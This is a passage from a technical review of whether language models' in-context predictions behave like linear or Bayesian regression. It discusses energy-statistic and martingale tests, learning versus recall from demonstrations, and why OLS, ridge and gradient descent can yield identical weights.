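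In the description-only case, the hiring and credit results are consistent with the low errors that Capstick and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 on clinical tasks. They also address two weaknesses of that evidence. First, Capstick and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to predict with a linear model, whereas the hiring prompt asked only for a score and a short explanation, and the basic credit prompt gave no guidance on how to decide. Second, GPT-3.5's errors may have been low because its answers barely changed, but nearly constant answers can't explain an R² of 0.90 or an AUC above 0.9.

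Weller and Barkett also tested prompts that did say how to weight the cues, describing each as a strong, moderate or weak indicator according to the weights fitted to the organisation's past decisions. They compared the models' fitted weights with the organisation's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets are proportional. For court rulings, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. For credit, no model exceeded 0.21. Like GPT-3.5 with its stated equation, these models did not reliably apply the weights given in the prompt.

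In one respect, the newer studies made a linear fit easier. Most of their cues were categories with a few levels, and the hiring scores ran from 3 to 9, so they never reached the ends of the scale. GPT-3.5 was given continuous values up to five standard deviations from the mean, where predictions are more likely to level off. The hiring result is evidence that judgements of plausible applicants are additive, but it doesn't show whether a forecast would stay linear in blood pressure across that wider range.

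## What the fitted weights show about learning from examples

Fitting linear models to a language model's predictions made with and without demonstrations gives two sets of implied weights. The difference between them shows what the demonstrations changed, but not necessarily how the model learned from them. Capstick and colleagues asked whether GPT-3.5 followed Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the probability of the demonstrated labels under those weights.

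### A test of Bayesian updating

The test starts from the in-context prior, the 500 sets of weights implied by description-only prompts. Capstick and colleagues centred a small Gaussian on each of these points and averaged the Gaussians, so that every possible set of weights had a probability. They then computed the posterior that this smoothed prior should yield after 25 demonstrations, using a Monte Carlo method that samples sets of weights in proportion to their probability. They compared the result with the in-context posterior, the weights implied by GPT-3.5's predictions when the prompt contained the same 25 demonstrations.

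They measured the difference with the energy statistic. Let X and X′ be independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ independent draws from the other. Then

H = (2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖) / 2E‖X − Y‖

where E is the average and the double bars give the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. If the distributions are identical, the three average distances are equal and H is 0. If every draw from one is 0 and every draw from the other is 1, H is 1. Two Gaussians of equal width whose centres lie one standard deviation apart have an H of 0.19.

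The table gives the mean and standard deviation of H over five sets of demonstrations.

| Task | Features | Energy statistic | Linear fit with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | Fairly close |
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | Fairly close |
| Hypothyroid | 4 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | Poor |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | Poor |

Capstick and colleagues set aside hypothyroid and breast cancer because their approximation errors were large. For diabetes, the two distributions also looked alike when plotted, which they took as a sign of Bayesian updating. For heart disease, the plots differed, so they concluded that GPT-3.5 applied Bayes' rule inconsistently.

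Breast cancer has the best score of the four, but its linear fit is poor, so the close match means little. With 31 coefficients and only 25 queries, many solutions fit equally well, and the implied weights depend partly on which one the fitting software picks. The software picks the same way with and without demonstrations. The 25 demonstrations can't determine 31 coefficients either, so the computed posterior keeps much of the prior, including whatever the software contributed to it. The two distributions could therefore match regardless of how GPT-3.5 used the demonstrations.

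### How much rests on 0.02 against 0.04

The gap between the diabetes and heart disease tasks is larger than the variation between sets of demonstrations, so chance alone doesn't explain it. Neither task shows an exact match, which would give an H of about 0.001 when comparing 500 draws with a very large sample from the same distribution.

The gap is also small in practical terms. If the two distributions were Gaussians of equal width, an H of 0.02 would mean that every weight was off by about 0.29 standard deviations, and an H of 0.04 would mean about 0.41. The theory gives no reason to count one of these values as Bayesian updating and the other as non-Bayesian.

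Scores for tasks with different numbers of features are even harder to compare. Shifting a single weight by one standard deviation gives an H of about 0.06 with four features, 0.02 with ten and 0.01 with thirty, because the other weights dilute the difference. Hypothyroid has the fewest features and the worst score, while breast cancer has the most features and the best score, so the number of features alone could explain why they rank where they do.

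Extreme values can also lower the score. In the example above, one distribution always gives 0 and the other always gives 1. Replacing 5% of the draws from each with draws from the same Gaussian of standard deviation 100 lowers H from 1 to 0.10, although the other 95% still disagree completely. This may matter for diabetes, where the distributions had long tails that Capstick and colleagues left out of their plot.

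More basically, a perfectly Bayesian predictor can fail the test. The ideal forecast uses the average weights given the demonstrations, so it has a single set of weights however uncertain those weights are. Suppose there is one feature, the prior for its weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and 25 demonstrations with a noise variance of 1 give an OLS slope of 0.5. The ideal predictor's weight moves from 0 to 0.48. Suppose also that small irregularities in its answers scatter the implied weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. The test treats this scatter as the prior. Twenty-five demonstrations barely shift a prior that narrow, so the computed posterior mean is about 0.005, and H is about 0.95.

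The spread of implied weights across prompts is therefore not the same as uncertainty about the weights. The two would match only if the model sampled weights in proportion to their probability and then used the same weights for all 25 queries. The test can show that demonstrations changed the predictions, but it is weak evidence for or against Bayesian updating.

### Weights the model states and weights it uses

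The in-context prior differed much more from the prior that GPT-3.5 produced when prompted for one, with energy statistics of 0.15 to 0.39. Either the prompted prior does not reliably reflect the model's knowledge or, as Capstick and colleagues suspect, the model did not use that knowledge in its predictions.

On urinary infection data, a linear model that started from GPT-3.5's stated prior was more accurate than one that started from an uninformative prior, at every number of training examples tested. Since the records were private, the stated weights must have contained some real knowledge.

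The stated weights look less trustworthy in other cases. Capstick and colleagues told GPT-3.5 only that a target was linear in three unnamed features, so it had no way to know the weights. It still stated average weights of 0.50, −0.32 and 0.56, with standard deviations of only about 0.1, and the resulting prior did worse than an uninformative one. For breast cancer, the stated weight of the cell image's mean texture was positive under some wordings of the prompt and negative under others. So both explanations probably apply, to different extents on different tasks.

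A low score in this comparison doesn't always mean agreement either. For heart disease, GPT-3.5 often stated a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, effectively an uninformative prior. Comparing this prior with weights centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives an H of 0.14, close to the 0.18 measured for that task.

### The martingale test

Another test for Bayesian learning does not use weights. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) starts from data whose order carries no information, such as repeated coin flips. By the martingale property, if a Bayesian learner generates more data from its own predictions and adds them to what it has seen, its predictions may change in any one run but must stay the same on average.

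For example, suppose a coin has landed heads three times in five flips. With a uniform prior on the chance of heads, the Bayesian prediction for the next flip is 4/7. If the learner generates a head, the prediction rises to 5/8, and if it generates a tail, the prediction falls to 1/2. The average is 4/7 × 5/8 + 3/7 × 1/2, which is 4/7 again. If a learner's average prediction drifts, it is treating the flips it generated as evidence about the coin, although they contain no new information.

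Falck and colleagues had six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, continue sequences of coin flips or Gaussian numbers, and checked whether the averages stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when generating 25 more, although GPT-4 failed in two of three settings. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 more. With Gaussian numbers, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions in others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and disease written in words.

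The failures on long sequences are the least informative because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small chances of a lapse accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The failures on short Gaussian sequences are stronger evidence.

Passing the test would not have shown that a model was Bayesian. A learner that predicts the observed share of heads, 3/5 in the example, also keeps the same prediction on average, because 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5. OLS passes too, because if we generate labels from its fitted line plus noise and refit, the new line equals the old one on average. Failing the test doesn't show that predictions are non-linear either, since a model could predict with a weighted sum of each query's features, with weights set in a way that breaks Bayes' rule.

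### Replies to the martingale test

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, but argue that the size of the departure matters more than its existence. They measure it as the average number of extra bits needed to encode the next observation using the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. After 256 coin flips, the average was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B.

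Another test used linear regression. The models received bare lists of x and y values, and their predictions were read from the probabilities of the next digit. For Qwen2.5-7B with one feature, the model's average predicted digit had a correlation of 0.935 with the Bayesian average after 25 demonstrations and 0.988 after 100. With two features, the correlations were 0.880 and 0.965.

To find out whether the predictions were specifically Bayesian, Chlon and colleagues compared them with OLS. With a broad prior, OLS and Bayesian regression give practically the same average prediction, so only the spread of the predictions can separate them. The Bayesian variance for a query x is

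σ² + xᵀΣx

where σ² is the noise variance and Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. OLS with a fixed noise level has only the first term. With one z-scored feature, 25 demonstrations and a known intercept, the Bayesian variance is σ² at x = 0 and 2σ² at x = 5.

With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were closer to the Bayesian distribution than to the OLS one for 95% of the prompts. But they were not very close to either, at 0.77 bits from the Bayesian distribution and 1.43 bits from OLS. With 16 demonstrations, the distances were 0.47 and 0.63 bits. These results are good evidence that the model became less certain when the data were less informative, but much weaker evidence that it computed a posterior.

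A linear fit to average predictions discards this information. To use it, a clinic would have to record the whole distribution of answers to each query. The temperature of 0.1 that Capstick and colleagues used would have hidden most of the spread.

In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead of invented numbers. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early drift was smaller when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues note that settled averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Their prompts contained no correct answers to learn from, so the result provides little evidence about learning from demonstrations.

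Other work builds on the same condition. *Martingale Score* (2025) regresses the change in a model's belief during written reasoning on its initial belief. Bayesian updating requires this slope to be zero. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the Bayesian description as approximate and filters out generated data that depart from it.

### Learning or recall

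A change in implied weights could mean that the model learned the new weights from the demonstrations, or that the demonstrations helped it recognise a familiar task and recall the answer. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) tried to separate these two explanations by changing what the prompt revealed.

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three real datasets: Indian students' chances of admission to graduate school, medical insurance costs in the United States, and used car prices. Each prompt had one to three features and 10, 30 or 100 demonstrations, and each dataset had 300 test rows. Some prompts gave the real names of the features and the outcome, while others called them "Feature 1" and "Output". A third version kept the real names but replaced the outcomes in the demonstrations with random numbers. A fourth had no demonstrations and instead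 gave the mean and standard deviation of the outcome.

With 10 demonstrations, prompts with real feature names gave much smaller errors than prompts with anonymous ones, but by 100 demonstrations the gap had nearly closed. Unrelated names, such as "Married" in place of "Smoker Status", worked no better than anonymous ones, so the benefit came from what the names meant. With 10 or 30 demonstrations, language models given real names generally beat ridge regression and random forests, which had only the numbers. On the admissions data, which the models were least likely to have seen in training, names made almost no difference.

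Bayesian regression would produce this pattern. With one standardised feature and a prior centred on a recalled weight, the posterior average is

weight = n/(n + λ) × OLS weight + λ/(n + λ) × recalled weight

where n is the number of demonstrations and λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. If λ is 10, the recalled weight counts for half of the total at n = 10 and for only 9% at n = 100. But any method that relies more on the data as they accumulate would look similar.

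Random outcomes gave the largest errors, and the errors grew with the number of demonstrations. Plain OLS errors would shrink instead, because slopes fitted to random outcomes get closer to zero as demonstrations are added, bringing the error down towards that of always predicting the average. The growing errors suggest that the models began with useful knowledge and that the false outcomes gradually displaced it. Nafar and colleagues conclude that language models combine learning and recall, in proportions that depend on the prompt.

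Anonymous names may not completely rule out recall. Adding features to anonymous prompts improved the predictions in ways that did not match the features' importance, except on the admissions data. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models recognised the numbers. They raise the same objection to the functions Vacareanu and colleagues invented, because they consider some of these too close to common formulas such as y = 10x. The objection is less convincing for the line with waves, because a model that recalled only the line would have missed the waves.

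The order of the demonstrations also mattered. When Nafar and colleagues sorted them by outcome, accuracy fell, and the average prediction moved up for ascending lists and down for descending ones. OLS, ridge and Bayesian regression do not depend on order, so none of them describes these predictions exactly.

Nafar and colleagues measured errors against true outcomes and did not fit linear models to the predictions. Combining the two methods would better distinguish weights that came from the demonstrations from weights that came from recall. A clinic could reflect every demonstrated outcome around the average, so that high values become low and low values high, and then recompute the implied weights. Only the weights that came from the demonstrations would change sign.

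### Different algorithms, same weights

Even when the weights clearly come from the demonstrations, different algorithms can produce the same weights. In the earlier example with labels 1, 2 and 6 at x = −1, 0 and 1, gradient descent with a step size of 1 gradually approaches the OLS slope of 2.5. For each step, the table shows the ridge penalty that gives the same slope, and the prior variance of the slope that gives it in Bayesian regression. The intercept is 3 in every case, provided its Bayesian prior is very broad.

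| Slope | Gradient steps | Ridge penalty λ | Bayesian prior variance (noise variance 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.22 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 2.41 | 3 | 1/13 | 13 |
| 2.50 | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited |

The three methods in each row make identical predictions for every query, so no number of queries to this prompt can distinguish them. Noise also makes it hard to tell one row from another. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 1 and the clinic fits a line to 25 of them, with queries spread evenly from −5 to 5, the standard error of the slope is 0.07. The slopes for three gradient steps and OLS differ by only 0.09.

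Changing the demonstrations helps tell the algorithms apart. With the same labels at x = −2, 0 and 2, one gradient step gives a slope of 3.33, ridge with λ = 1 gives 1.11, and OLS gives 1.25. Comparing implied weights over many prompts can therefore rule out a particular step size or penalty. It can't distinguish OLS from gradient descent that adjusts its step size to each prompt and runs until it converges, because both give the same weights on every prompt.

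Evidence from inside the network can narrow the choice further, as the probes of small transformers did, but it can still leave more than one method possible. Chlon and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-7B during coin-flip prediction and found that they could read the numbers of flips and heads from its internal vectors. They then copied the relevant part of these vectors from one prompt into another. This restored 85% to 88% of the difference between the two prompts' predictions, whereas copying random parts of the same size restored none, so the model did use those counts. But a Bayesian learner needs the same counts as one that predicts the observed share of heads. In regression, OLS, ridge and Bayesian averaging with a Gaussian prior can all work from the same sums of xᵢxᵢᵀ and yᵢxᵢ, so finding those sums in a network would not show which method it used.
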